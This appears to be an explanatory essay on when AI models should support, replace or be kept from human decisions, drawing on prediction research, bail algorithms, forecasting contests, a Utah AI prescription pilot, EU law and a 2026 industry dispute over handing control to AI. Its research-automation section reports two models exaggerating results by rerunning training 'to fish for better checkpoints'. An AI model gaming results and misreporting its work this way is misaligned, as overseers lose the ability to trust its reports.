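A government could tax the owners and share out the money. Brynjolfsson accepts this in principle, but thinks people who are no longer needed would be in a weak position to defend their share. He compares this to free trade, where economists proposed that the winners compensate the losers, but the winners went back on the deal once they had gained power. He also thinks current incentives favour automation too much. In the United States in 2021, for example, the top federal tax rate was 37% on income from work and 20% on long-term capital gains.

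Brynjolfsson adds that augmentation creates more wealth than automation in the long run. If the mythical inventor Daedalus had automated every job in ancient Greece, the Greeks would have had unlimited clay pots and plenty of leisure, but their living standards and health would have been far below today's. Most of the value created since then has come from new goods and services. This argument is less persuasive if machines can also invent new goods.

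Workers may not gain from a technology even when a person stays in the process. Acemoglu and colleagues compare three hypothetical tools for aircraft maintenance. The first gives an untrained worker exact instructions, so airlines no longer need to pay for a mechanic's expertise. The second gives trained mechanics advice on tests and repairs, which extends their abilities but also lets novices compete with experienced colleagues. The third trains mechanics in spacecraft maintenance, a field with a shortage of experts and almost no existing workers to displace. Acemoglu and colleagues consider only technology that creates new tasks, as the third tool does, unambiguously good for workers.

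Another economist, Gans, argues in *wtf is pro worker ai* that there is a tension in their definition of "pro-worker" technology. Such technology is supposed to expand workers' abilities and make their expertise more valuable, but expertise is valuable partly because it is scarce, and spreading it makes it less scarce. Gans points out that universal schooling made literacy less scarce, yet nobody calls schooling bad for workers. He also doubts that anyone can predict which of these effects a given tool will have.

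The bargaining argument is about who benefits from a technology, not whether a person with a model decides well. A patient choosing between a doctor using a model and a more accurate model alone gains nothing medically from protecting the doctor's salary. The argument also conflicts with the advice to give models more information. Brynjolfsson notes that digitised knowledge can be transferred to someone else's ownership, unlike knowledge in a worker's head. Employees who record what they know may therefore improve their company's decisions while weakening their own bargaining position.

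### What a human–AI team needs

The arguments about knowledge, mistakes and goals show how a person could improve on a model. *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making* (Gonzalez, Donahue and colleagues, 2026, *PNAS Nexus*) sets out how to organise the work so that this happens. Its framework divides a team's thinking into reasoning, memory and attention, with a fourth part for coordinating them.

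| | The model's part | People's part |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | Tracks goals, points out assumptions and conflicts, argues the other side | Set goals, question the output, weigh competing values |
| Memory | Finds past decisions and their sources, keeps track of who knows what | Check the sources, add experience that nobody wrote down |
| Attention | Watches for anomalies, ranks what is urgent | Handle ambiguous or new cases, change priorities |
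| Coordination | Follows procedures and keeps records | Decide who has authority, reorganise when conditions change |

A team should state its goals and limits at the start and agree on who decides what. In a bank, for instance, a model could score loan applications while loan officers decide the borderline ones. By the definition used here, the model has replaced people on the clear cases if nobody looks at them. The team also needs rules for when the model must pass a case to a person, and its members need practice in questioning and overriding the model. Afterwards, the team should review its errors and use them to change the model and the procedures.

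The framework is demanding. A hospital might be able to follow it, but someone using a chatbot to weigh a job offer has no colleagues to enforce the rules. The framework is a synthesis of earlier research, with no new experiment. Gonzalez and colleagues acknowledge that much of the evidence comes from laboratory studies, small deployments and early prototypes, and that the results may not carry over to long-term or high-stakes use.

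The advice to evaluate how a team works, as well as its results, is especially useful for judgement calls, which have no results to score. Someone choosing between higher pay and dinners with a parent can still check whether they settled their own priorities before reading the model's recommendation, and whether they seriously considered rejecting it.

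## The case for letting the model decide

The arguments for augmentation assume that a person's judgement improves a model's answer. Psychologists have tested that assumption since the 1950s, first with simple formulas and later with machine learning. For many kinds of prediction, the person added little or made the result worse. Supporters of replacement conclude that people should choose the method and check how it performs over many cases, but not intervene in individual cases.

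### Formulas against experts

The psychologist Paul Meehl began this line of research with *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). Suppose a parole board has a prisoner's age, record and test scores and wants to predict whether he will break parole. An expert can read the file and form a view, or a clerk can put the same facts into a fixed formula. Meehl found up to 20 studies that compared the two. In all but one, the formula was about as accurate as the experts or more accurate.

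*Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) reviewed 136 studies from medicine and psychology that compared experts' predictions with those of formulas. The formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, the formulas clearly beat the experts in 33–47% of the studies, and the experts clearly beat the formulas in 6–16%. More experienced experts did no better against the formulas, and experts did relatively worse when their information included an interview. Since a formula costs almost nothing to run, equal accuracy also favours using it.

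The formulas can be simple. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) describes a study in which 80 graduate students predicted the grades of 90 first-year students from ten pieces of information. A correlation of 1 would mean perfect prediction, and 0 would mean none.

| Source of the prediction | Correlation with actual grades |
|---|---|
| Average human judge | 0.33 |
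| Formula fitted to imitate a judge | 0.50 |
| Formula that weights all ten items equally | 0.60 |

The imitation formula learned only from the judge's own predictions, yet it predicted better than the judge because it applied the judge's approach consistently. Dawes concluded that people are good at identifying which facts matter and whether each should raise or lower the prediction, but poor at combining them. People still chose the ten items for his formulas, so the formulas replaced human judgement only in weighing the information.

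### Broken legs

An expert could start from the formula's answer and correct it where necessary. In an example from Meehl, a formula gives a 90% chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, but an observer who knows that the professor has just broken his leg should clearly ignore the formula.

A broken leg is an unusually good reason for an exception, since nobody can doubt it and it almost certainly keeps the professor at home. Experts usually want to make exceptions on weaker evidence. A job candidate may seem confident, or a defendant may look sorry, but neither impression predicts much. Experts who make exceptions for such impressions override the formula too often.

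*Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1989) describes a study by Leli and Filskov in which clinicians used test results to judge whether patients had a mental impairment caused by brain damage. A statistical rule was right in 83% of cases and experienced clinicians in 58%. When the clinicians could also see the rule's answer, they were right in 75%, still less often than if they had always accepted it. Overriding a rule improves accuracy only when the person is right more often than the rule on the cases they override.

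Language models weaken the broken-leg argument in one respect. Meehl's formula had no input for an injury, but anyone can tell a language model about the broken leg in a sentence. A person who knows such a fact therefore has reason to give it to the model, and has reason to make the decision themselves only if they recognise the fact's importance too late to pass it on or cannot put it into words.

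### Noise

The imitation formula's success points to a general weakness in human judgement: unwanted variation in judgements that ought to be the same. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein (2021) call this "noise". They describe a 1981 study in which 208 US federal judges each sentenced the defendants in the same 16 hypothetical cases. The judges agreed unanimously on whether to impose prison in only three cases. The average sentence was 7.0 years, and two judges picked at random differed by 3.8 years on average.

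People also disagree with themselves. In another study from the book, software developers estimated on two separate days how long the same task would take, and their estimates differed by 71% on average. *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (Harford, 2026) describes how the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed in the 1980s that highly respected analysts held fundamentally different views on how the Cold War was going, which made him wonder what the word "expert" meant.

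For judgements with a correct answer, noise adds to error in the same way as bias, the amount by which judgements are wrong on average:

average squared error = bias² + noise²

Suppose a garage's mechanics overestimate repair costs by $1,000 on average, and their errors have a standard deviation of $3,000. With errors measured in thousands of dollars, their average squared error is 1² + 3² = 10. A formula that always overestimates by $2,000 has an average squared error of 2² + 0² = 4. The formula is more accurate overall, even though its bias is twice as large.

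Noise also matters on judgement calls, where nobody can calculate bias. Even if several sentences are defensible for the same crime, it seems unfair for a defendant's years in prison to depend on which judge was free that morning. This gives supporters of replacement an argument that doesn't require knowing the correct decision. However, it is an argument for consistency, which sentencing guidelines or an average of several judges' views can also provide.

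A language model is less consistent than a formula. Its answer can change with the wording of the question, and many products add some randomness to its choice of words. An organisation that wants to remove noise has to use the same model version, instructions and case format every time. If it succeeds, any error the model makes will recur in every similar case, whereas the errors of many separate judges partly cancel out.

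### Bail and the outcomes nobody observed

In a bail decision, a judge chooses whether a defendant will wait for trial at home or in jail, based largely on a prediction of what the defendant would do if released. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues trained a machine-learning algorithm on several hundred thousand New York City cases to predict whether released defendants would fail to appear in court. In their simulation, using the algorithm to choose whom to release could cut failures to appear by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut the number of people jailed by up to 41.9% without more failures to appear. Judges had released nearly half of the defendants whom the algorithm placed in the riskiest 1%.

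Such comparisons are difficult because nobody knows what jailed defendants would have done if released. A judge may have jailed someone with a low-risk record because they behaved threateningly in court. Researchers who assumed this person would behave like released defendants with similar records would overestimate how well the algorithm performs.

Kleinberg and colleagues got around this by using differences between judges. The courts assigned cases almost at random, so lenient and strict judges saw similar defendants. In a made-up example, each group of judges sees 100 people. The lenient judges release 90, of whom 18 fail to appear, and the strict judges release 80, of whom 15 fail to appear. The researchers use the algorithm to pick the ten riskiest of the lenient judges' 90 for jail. If six of those ten had failed to appear, 12 failures remain among the other 80, compared with 15 among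 the strict judges' 80. All the outcomes are known because everyone in the calculation was released.

This method can only simulate jailing people whom judges released. For the headline figures, Kleinberg and colleagues also had to estimate how some jailed defendants would have behaved if released, and they tested the results under more pessimistic assumptions.

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied judges who saw an algorithm's recommendation and could override it. They measured how misconduct among released defendants changed from strict judges to lenient ones, then extended that pattern to an imaginary judge who released everyone. This gave an estimate of misconduct for all defendants, which they used to work out how many of those in jail would have misbehaved if released. For instance, if 20 of 100 similar defendants would misbehave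 on release, and a judge releases 70 of whom 10 misbehave, then 10 of the 30 in jail would have misbehaved too. The estimate depends on how well the pattern extends beyond the most lenient real judge.

The study found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm. These judges were more likely to use relevant information that the algorithm lacked, and less likely to overreact to striking events. Some bail cases therefore do involve facts that justify overriding the algorithm, but few judges can recognise them. The findings support removing the power to override from most judges and keeping it for the few with a good record, provided the court measures each judge's record.

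### Forecasts

The formulas and the bail algorithm needed many past cases with known outcomes and a fixed list of facts about each. Few open-ended questions have either, so until recently supporters of replacing human judgement had little evidence for their case on such questions. Language models can attempt these questions, and forecasting contests now compare the models directly with skilled people.

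Metaculus, a forecasting platform, regularly compares ten of its professional forecasters with the ten best automated forecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals led by 0.26 points per question that summer. If the two teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time, so the result is effectively a tie. The professionals had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026.

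Four of the ten professionals beat every bot, so the best people still have an edge as individuals. The choice of bots also matters. A team of all 274 lost to the professionals by about 12 points per question, so letting the model decide is good advice only for someone who knows which model to use.

A second test supports the same conclusion. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that models had likely matched superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. Good Judgment, a company that sells human forecasts, objected in *Not So Fast* that many of the questions were about things like football goals and temperature records, rather than the unfamiliar political situations its clients ask about. It also pointed out that nobody had checked whether top systems reason for themselves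 or largely copy betting market prices. The company has a commercial interest in the answer, but both points limit what the result shows about the decisions organisations face.

Even if people and models forecast about equally well, combining them may help little if their errors overlap. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, found that people and language models tended to err in the same direction on forecasting and social science questions. In the earlier test of 100 questions, where the person scores 60 and the model 80, both were wrong on 8 because their mistakes were independent. Suppose instead that both are wrong on 14. They then disagree on 32 questions, and the model is right on 26 of these. To improve on the model, the person must pick the right side in more than 81% of disagreements, up from 73% with independent mistakes. Even perfect choices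 would give a score of 86, down from 92.

Byun and Wilder also asked when a person who doesn't know how good the model is can be certain of gaining from it. When the errors run in the same direction, their condition is:

γ < δ × (share of the variation in the person's estimates that is noise)

Here γ is the largest plausible overlap between the person's errors and the model's, and δ is the weakest plausible link between the model's predictions and the truth. The condition is easiest to meet when the model is good and the person's estimates are mostly noise. But the person then has little to contribute, and Byun and Wilder describe this case as a move towards automation. Telling models to look for factors that others might miss reduced the shared errors but did not reliably remove them.

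### Choosing experiments and inventing methods

Research is a harder test of open-ended judgement, because a researcher has to decide what to try next. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) gave models and 24 human experts eight AI research problems in areas such as selecting training data. Participants could only propose experiments and interpret the results, and the same coding agent ran everyone's experiments, so programming skill made no difference. Each attempt had up to 40 hours on one AI chip.

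Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert attempt on each problem (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), so a result that took the expert 40 hours of computing would take the model about 17. An average attempt cost $282 with the model and $9,123 with an expert, including the expert's pay. A laboratory with a clear measure of success and a limited budget therefore has good reason to let the model choose the experiments.

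The problems were easier to judge than most research because a quick, reliable score showed whether each experiment had helped. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the score on four problems, the older Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 times the experts' to 0.54 times. However, the experts had worked with the score, and four problems are too few for a firm conclusion. The best experts first measured how much results varied by chance and ignored any improvement smaller than that, while another Anthropic model, Fable 5.1, rarely repeated an experiment to check.

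Jaffe and Sherburn found no component new to the research literature in the 540 model submissions they classified, or in any of the experts' submissions. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI in which models did have to produce something new. Two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5, each had 3,000 hours of computing to devise a better way of training language models. Their results were compared with a method that human researchers had recently published and neither model had seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, and Fable 5 achieved none.

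Both models also exaggerated their results. They repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a good score, and the repeats appear in Fable 5's working notes as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". A laboratory that relies on such reports has to check them, which takes some of the expert time it hoped to save. Newer models whose training data probably included the published method did better, but they did not fully match it either.

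People cannot score a choice of research problem in this way. Anthropic therefore built a test from 92 pairs of safety research proposals to measure how often a model prefers the same proposal as experienced researchers. Anthropic estimates that human researchers agree with the test's answers 77% of the time. A lower score would show that a model's taste differs from the researchers', but not whose taste is better. The evidence for replacing human judgement is therefore much stronger in choosing the next step towards a measured goal than in choosing the goal.

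High scores can also hide unusual behaviour. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared five models from 2024 and 2025 with 360 people on three psychological tests. Most of the models scored higher than the people. In a betting game, however, people staked more as the odds improved, while the models' stakes changed much less. This difference matters even to someone interested only in results, because a model that ignores a change people would respond to may do well under the conditions of the test and badly under others.

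### When the alternative is no expert

The comparisons so far have been between a model and an expert, but many people have no expert to consult. Luis Wenus, whose company Nolla Health offers AI prescriptions, argues that AI will matter most for people who would otherwise get no care. About one in three Americans lives where health care is hard to reach, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026).

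On this argument, a model can be worth using even if it is worse than a doctor. Suppose a dermatologist would choose a suitable treatment for 95% of patients and a model for 85%, but only 60% of patients can see a dermatologist.

| Arrangement | Suitable treatments per 100 patients |
|---|---|
| Dermatologists only | 57 |
| Model for everyone | 85 |
| Dermatologists for 60, model for the other 40 | 91 |

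The model helps most when it serves people who could not otherwise see a dermatologist, and replacing the dermatologists as well would lower the total. In practice, it may be hard to limit the model to those people, since a cheap and instant service will also attract people who could have seen a doctor. The table also counts an unsuitable treatment as no worse than none, which may be roughly true of a mild skin cream but not of a drug that can cause serious harm.

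### Prescribing in stages in Utah

In October 2026 Utah began a one-year pilot in which Nolla Health's AI issues first prescriptions to adults with non-severe acne. The service starts at $4.99 a month (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). The AI uses photographs of the face and structured medical information to choose from a set of approved treatments, all applied to the skin. Physicians' involvement is planned to decrease in three stages, according to ASCO AI in Oncology.

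| Stage | Coverage | What the physician does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 patients | Approves every prescription before the patient receives it |
| 2 | 500 patients | Reviews prescriptions daily, after the AI has issued them |
| 3 | Later patients | Reviews a weekly sample |

*Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026) describes Utah's pilots as a test of whether technology can widen access without replacing human medical judgement. By the definitions used here, replacement begins in the second stage, because the patient receives the prescription before a physician looks at it. The physician can still correct mistakes and notice patterns. The patient still chooses whether to use the treatment at every stage, so the AI replaces only the doctor's decision.

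Starting with close review is a sensible way to introduce replacement, but rare harms are hard to detect in a small number of patients. If 500 patients have no serious reaction, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 500, by a statistical rule of thumb. Nolla Health reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its system's recommendations, but this is weaker evidence than patients' results, especially if the clinicians saw the AI's recommendation before forming their own view.

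Utah's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) bars Nolla Health from using its terms of service to escape liability for harm caused by the AI's output. The agreement also makes clear that the state is not endorsing the technology. It is less certain whether federal law allows the service. Sara Gerke, a law professor, told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can waive its own rules but not federal ones, and asked whether the system counts as a medical device that needs federal approval.

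Utah's doctors have resisted an earlier pilot, in which a system from the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions, and the state's medical board wanted it stopped (Constantin, 2026, *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board*). One question was whether the system should have to see a patient's existing health record. To address it, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) compared the information the system has with what clinicians ordinarily have when they renew prescriptions. The comparison is fair because doctors don't always have full records either, but it doesn't show that renewing prescriptions without them is safe.

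### Who chooses the target

A model can decide better only in relation to some goal, and a person has to choose that goal. In the bail example, the 24.7% reduction in failures to appear and the 41.9% reduction in jailing come from two different policies based on the same predictions. The data don't show how many people a city should jail to prevent one missed court date. Judges may also care about things the algorithm was not predicting, such as violence against a victim or the effect of jail on a defendant's children, so a judge who seems to make mistakes may be pursuing a different goal.

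Supporters of replacement reply that judges face the same choices and make them privately, case by case. With an algorithm, a legislature can set the goal once, in public, and voters can object. This is an advantage when people can state the goal in advance, but not when they discover what they want only by considering the options, as the person with the job offer did.

The target may also be a poor substitute for what people care about. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined an algorithm that helped US hospitals select patients for extra care. Its designers used future medical costs as a measure of need. The health system had spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so the algorithm rated the Black patients as less in need. Correcting this would have raised the share of Black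 patients selected for extra care from 17.7% to 46.5%.

More accurate predictions would not have solved the problem, because the algorithm already predicted costs well. Court data carry a similar risk. If police stop some groups more often, arrest records will overstate those groups' share of crime, and an algorithm that predicts arrests accurately will reproduce the overstatement.

Human experts learned from the same past, so this objection alone isn't a reason to prefer them. Kleinberg and colleagues found that their algorithm could reduce failures to appear while lowering the share of Black and Hispanic defendants in jail. Researchers can also run an algorithm on thousands of cases and change its target, as Obermeyer and colleagues did, which is much harder with a judge.

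Language models are harder to audit this way. Researchers can test one on many cases and look for unequal treatment. But the bail algorithm had one stated target, while a language model's choices depend on its training data, its developer's decisions and the wording of each request. A hospital that asks a language model which patients to treat first must therefore write down what it means by "first" and test whether the model follows that definition.

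## The case for reserving some decisions to people

A hospital can test whether its model follows the hospital's definition of "first", but no such test can show that the model should decide. The third view of models and human judgement holds that some decisions belong to people even where a model would make them better.

A neighbour may know exactly how a couple should invest their savings and still have no right to move the money. Estlund (2008), in *Democratic Authority*, calls it a fallacy to infer from someone's expertise that they are entitled to be the boss. Raz (1986), in *The Morality of Freedom*, comes closer to the case for replacement. He argues that an authority is legitimate for people who would more often do what they have reason to do by following it than by relying on their own judgement, provided that getting the matter right is more important than deciding it for oneself.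 A sufficiently good model would seem to meet the first condition. The second is plausible for choosing a route to the airport, but much less so for choosing whom to marry.

People who want to reserve decisions give different reasons for doing so, and each reason covers a different set of decisions.

### Reasons from someone who can answer for them

Someone who loses a benefit or a loan can reasonably expect an explanation from a person who could have decided otherwise, and who has to correct the decision if the reasons turn out to be bad. A language model can write reasons, but they may reveal little about why a decision came out as it did, as shown by the model that explained opposite conclusions about the same radiology report.

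AUSPUBLAW's *Reason giving without reasoners* (2025) discusses a plan in Nevada to have an AI tool draft rulings on disputed unemployment claims. The tool uses hearing transcripts and documents to recommend that the state approve, deny or modify a claim. A human referee signs the ruling if they agree. Otherwise they revise it, and the agency investigates the discrepancy. The stated aim was to cut the time for a ruling from three hours to five minutes. A referee can hardly weigh a whole hearing in five minutes, so the signature shows only that the reasons looked plausible. Agreeing is also easier, because only disagreement leads to an investigation.

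Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, points out that no jurisdiction has defined such a right precisely. He considers several justifications for it and, according to The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision*, finds each inadequate. He would rather give people a right to better decisions, whether a person or a machine makes them. Human explanations can also be unreliable, which is one reason to agree with him. The 208 judges who gave the same hypothetical defendants such different sentences could presumably all have given reasons.

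A defender of human decisions can reply that it is valuable to have a person who must answer for a decision, even if the reasons they give don't accurately describe their thinking. A higher court can reject a judge's bad reasons, and the judge then has to do better in the next case. This is a good reply, but it doesn't require a person to make every initial decision. An organisation can also be answerable, as Nolla Health is for its AI's prescriptions in Utah. Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, propose an individual right to challenge AI decisions, modelled on due process, the legal guarantee of a fair procedure. Under such a right, a model could make the first decision and a person could hear the objection.

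### Public power and democratic authority

A government can imprison, tax and deport people. Citizens put up with decisions they consider wrong partly because officials make those decisions under laws that voters can change. If an immigration ministry let a company's model decide asylum claims, the company's choices about training would affect who may stay in the country, and voters could not remove the people who made those choices.

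Supporters of replacement can answer that a legislature could authorise the model, just as it authorises sentencing guidelines. This meets much of the objection, but legislators still need to know what they are authorising and be able to take the power back. It is harder to know what they are authorising with a language model than with a formula that fits on a page, and taking the power back becomes harder as the officials who used to do the work retire and nobody replaces them.

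### Choices that make up one's own life

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that a person's own way of arranging their life is best because it is their own, even if someone else could design a better one. Suppose a model predicted that the person with the job offer would be happier in the other city, and accepted the offer on their behalf. The prediction might be right and the person might be grateful, but they would not have made one of the largest decisions of their life themselves.

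One objection to the argument from autonomy is that people often let others choose for them, as when a friend picks the restaurant or a fund manager picks the shares, and nobody thinks this makes their lives less their own. Delegating is itself a choice, at least while the person sets the terms and can end the arrangement. The argument therefore supports a right to decide for oneself, but not a duty to do so.

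The argument from autonomy also covers only decisions about the chooser's own life. A doctor who prefers to read a scan unaided cannot appeal to autonomy if a model would read it better, because the patient bears the consequences.

### What European law requires

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply to decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Where the exception is contract or consent, a machine may decide first, but the person can then demand human intervention, state their view and contest the decision.

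The word "solely" matters because a company might try to escape the article by adding a nominal human step. Courts have therefore looked at what the person contributes. In its *SCHUFA* judgment of December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice considered a German credit agency that calculated people's scores and sold them to banks. The agency argued that the banks made the decisions, but the court ruled that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to lend. In a 2023 case about drivers whom Uber had removed from its platform, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that the human review was little more than a symbolic act.

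These rulings come close to a test of whether the outcome would have changed if the model had favoured the other option. They leave many intermediate cases unsettled, such as a loan officer who follows the score in 80% of cases and can say why in each. Adam-Prassl (2026), in *The Right to a Human Decision*, considers the purposes offered for that right, from accurate decisions to individual dignity, and concludes that it has failed to serve any of them. He wants the law to foster human agency by other means, since keeping a person in the process is no longer enough.

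The EU's AI Act imposes duties before anyone makes a decision. It classes some AI systems as high-risk, including those that screen job applicants, assess creditworthiness or help courts apply the law. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Another article requires organisations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

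These duties do not apply yet. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed high-risk uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by other EU safety laws (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

### Oversight that people may be unable to perform

Green (2021) surveyed government policies that require human oversight of algorithms and found that people largely cannot do the checking these policies assume. Green argues that the policies also do harm, because a promise of human oversight makes it easier for an agency to adopt a faulty or controversial algorithm. When something goes wrong, the agency and the company that sold the system can blame the person who approved the output. Elish (2019) calls this person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

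Overseers' working conditions add to the problem. Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) quotes Green as saying that overseers "are on a tight schedule" with many cases to review. The Nevada referee is one such overseer. If the tool denies a valid claim and the referee signs the decision, the record will show a human error.

Green proposes moving oversight from individuals to institutions. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that any human oversight it plans will work. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval. This also addresses the worry about public power, since citizens would have a say before the system is used.

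One reply to Green is that better rules could address the reasons oversight fails. Article 14 puts part of the burden on developers and names automation bias as a hazard. This improves on simply ordering an official to check the output, but people who know about a bias can still have it, and experiments on deference give little reason for confidence. Some people also oversee algorithms well, as a minority of the judges in the bail study did. An agency that tested its overseers to find such people would have the kind of evidence Green asks for.

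Another reply is that human involvement has purposes besides catching errors. A claimant may want somebody to listen, and a person can do that without being more accurate than the model. This supports shifting staff time to contested rulings. Suppose an agency issues 1,000 rulings a month and has a referee spend five minutes on each. If 50 claimants contest their rulings, the same 5,000 minutes would allow 100 minutes for each of them. But people who are ill, busy or afraid of officials may not object even when the ruling is wrong, so the agency would also need to check a random sample of uncontested rulings.

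### The dispute of November 2026

In late 2026, AI companies publicly disagreed about who should make decisions. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026), published on 25 November, reported a common view inside Anthropic that humanity should hand some decisions to superintelligent AI, meaning systems far more intelligent than people. The reasoning resembles the case for self-driving cars. Supporters of this view think that once AI can demonstrably prevent disasters or cure diseases better than any person, refusing to hand over control becomes irrational or even unethical.

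Executives at other AI companies objected without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. Sam Altman of OpenAI called a gradual handover a "terrible idea" (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). On 30 November, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, which gives human control as a reason to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

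Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied to the Axios report the day it appeared. He called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted to surrender human free will, and wrote that society should never give up legitimacy or self-determination for the sake of efficiency or security. He distinguished between letting AI govern society, which he opposes, and letting it complete a task such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software. He argued that giving AI more autonomy over tasks would save many lives in some cases, but that companies may need to slow or stop some deployments to protect jobs, and to limit how far AI builds its own successors. He also accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products" (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*).

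Axios stood by its report. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026) noted that Amodei's reply did not address his earlier remarks. In February he had said that people would want to turn decisions over to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases". Mills reports that Amodei has also said there will be many cases where people should stay in charge even if they decide worse. The two remarks are compatible, and in the second he takes the view that accuracy alone does not settle who should decide.

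Amodei's distinction between completing tasks and governing is clear in extreme cases. A self-driving car, for example, leaves the speed limit to the legislature. But drafting a ruling on an unemployment claim is both a task and a small act of government, because thousands of such rulings determine what the law means in practice. Castro also reports a warning from the historian Yuval Noah Harari that people may stop understanding finance, politics and science. Voters would then keep their formal powers but not know how to use them, and AI would have come to govern by completing tasks. The distinction therefore holds only while people can still set the goals, follow what the system is doing and stop it.

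Some critics doubt that any of the companies has a way to ensure this. Dean Ball of OpenAI says there is a "silent consensus" in the industry that machines will replace people as the driving force of society. He told an audience at Harvard that people share this view because they think the change is inevitable, not because they think it is good (The Harvard Crimson, *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*, 2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, argues that the companies reject a handover but have no workable alternative, and that the only alternative he knows of that isn't at least as bad is not building superintelligence. Lovely (2026), in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, objects that nobody voted for the attempt to build machines that replace people. On the argument from public power, this is a serious objection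 to every company making that attempt, including those that promise to keep people in control.

### A prison sentence

Sentencing a burglar involves predicting whether they will reoffend and judging how many years the burglary deserves. No amount of data on reoffending can settle the second question, though a model could still make sentences more consistent.

The argument from autonomy barely applies to sentencing, because the defendant doesn't choose the sentence and the judge isn't deciding about their own life. The arguments from accountability and public power apply fully. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a commercial program that scores a defendant's risk of reoffending. Judges may not treat the score as decisive and must give other reasons that independently support the sentence. The AI Act's preamble similarly allows AI to support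 judges but not to replace them in the final decision.

If a legislature approved a sentencing model after public debate, and anyone could appeal to a human judge, much of the case against the model would be gone. The remaining objection depends on what punishment is for. In *Punishment, Communication, and Community*, Duff (2001) understands punishment as a message of blame from a community to an offender, who should be able to respond. A model cannot blame anyone on the community's behalf in this sense. Someone who thinks punishment serves only to prevent crime will find this objection unconvincing and has less reason to insist on a judge.

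*“Cyborg Justice” and the Risk of Technological–Legal Lock-In* (Crootof, 2019) describes a further, practical risk. A model trained on past criminal sentences will tend to repeat them, and if judges follow it, their sentences become the next model's training data. Sentences for drug possession, for instance, could then stay the same even if attitudes to it changed.

A court could gain some of a model's consistency and still have a person answerable for the decision. The judge would first write a provisional sentence with reasons. The model would then show the range of sentences in similar cases, and a judge who wanted to go outside that range would have to explain why. This would probably reduce inconsistency less than letting the model decide.

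### A choice of cancer treatment

A man with early prostate cancer can often choose between regular monitoring, surgery and radiotherapy. A British trial randomly assigned 1,643 men to these options. Hamdy, Donovan and colleagues (2023) reported deaths and spread of the cancer after about 15 years, and Donovan, Hamdy and colleagues (2023) reported side effects after 12 years.

| | Monitoring | Surgery | Radiotherapy |
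|---|---|---|---|
| Died of prostate cancer | 3.1% | 2.2% | 2.9% |
| Cancer spread to other parts of the body | 9.4% | 4.7% | 5.0% |
| Used pads for leaking urine | 11% | 24% | 8% |

Radiotherapy also led to more trouble with bowel control. The risk of dying from the cancer was similar in all three groups, so the choice depends largely on how a man weighs the chance that the cancer spreads against side effects he may live with for decades. A better model could replace these averages with an accurate forecast for one patient, and he would be wise to prefer it to a doctor's less accurate one, but it still wouldn't determine how much he should mind leaking urine.

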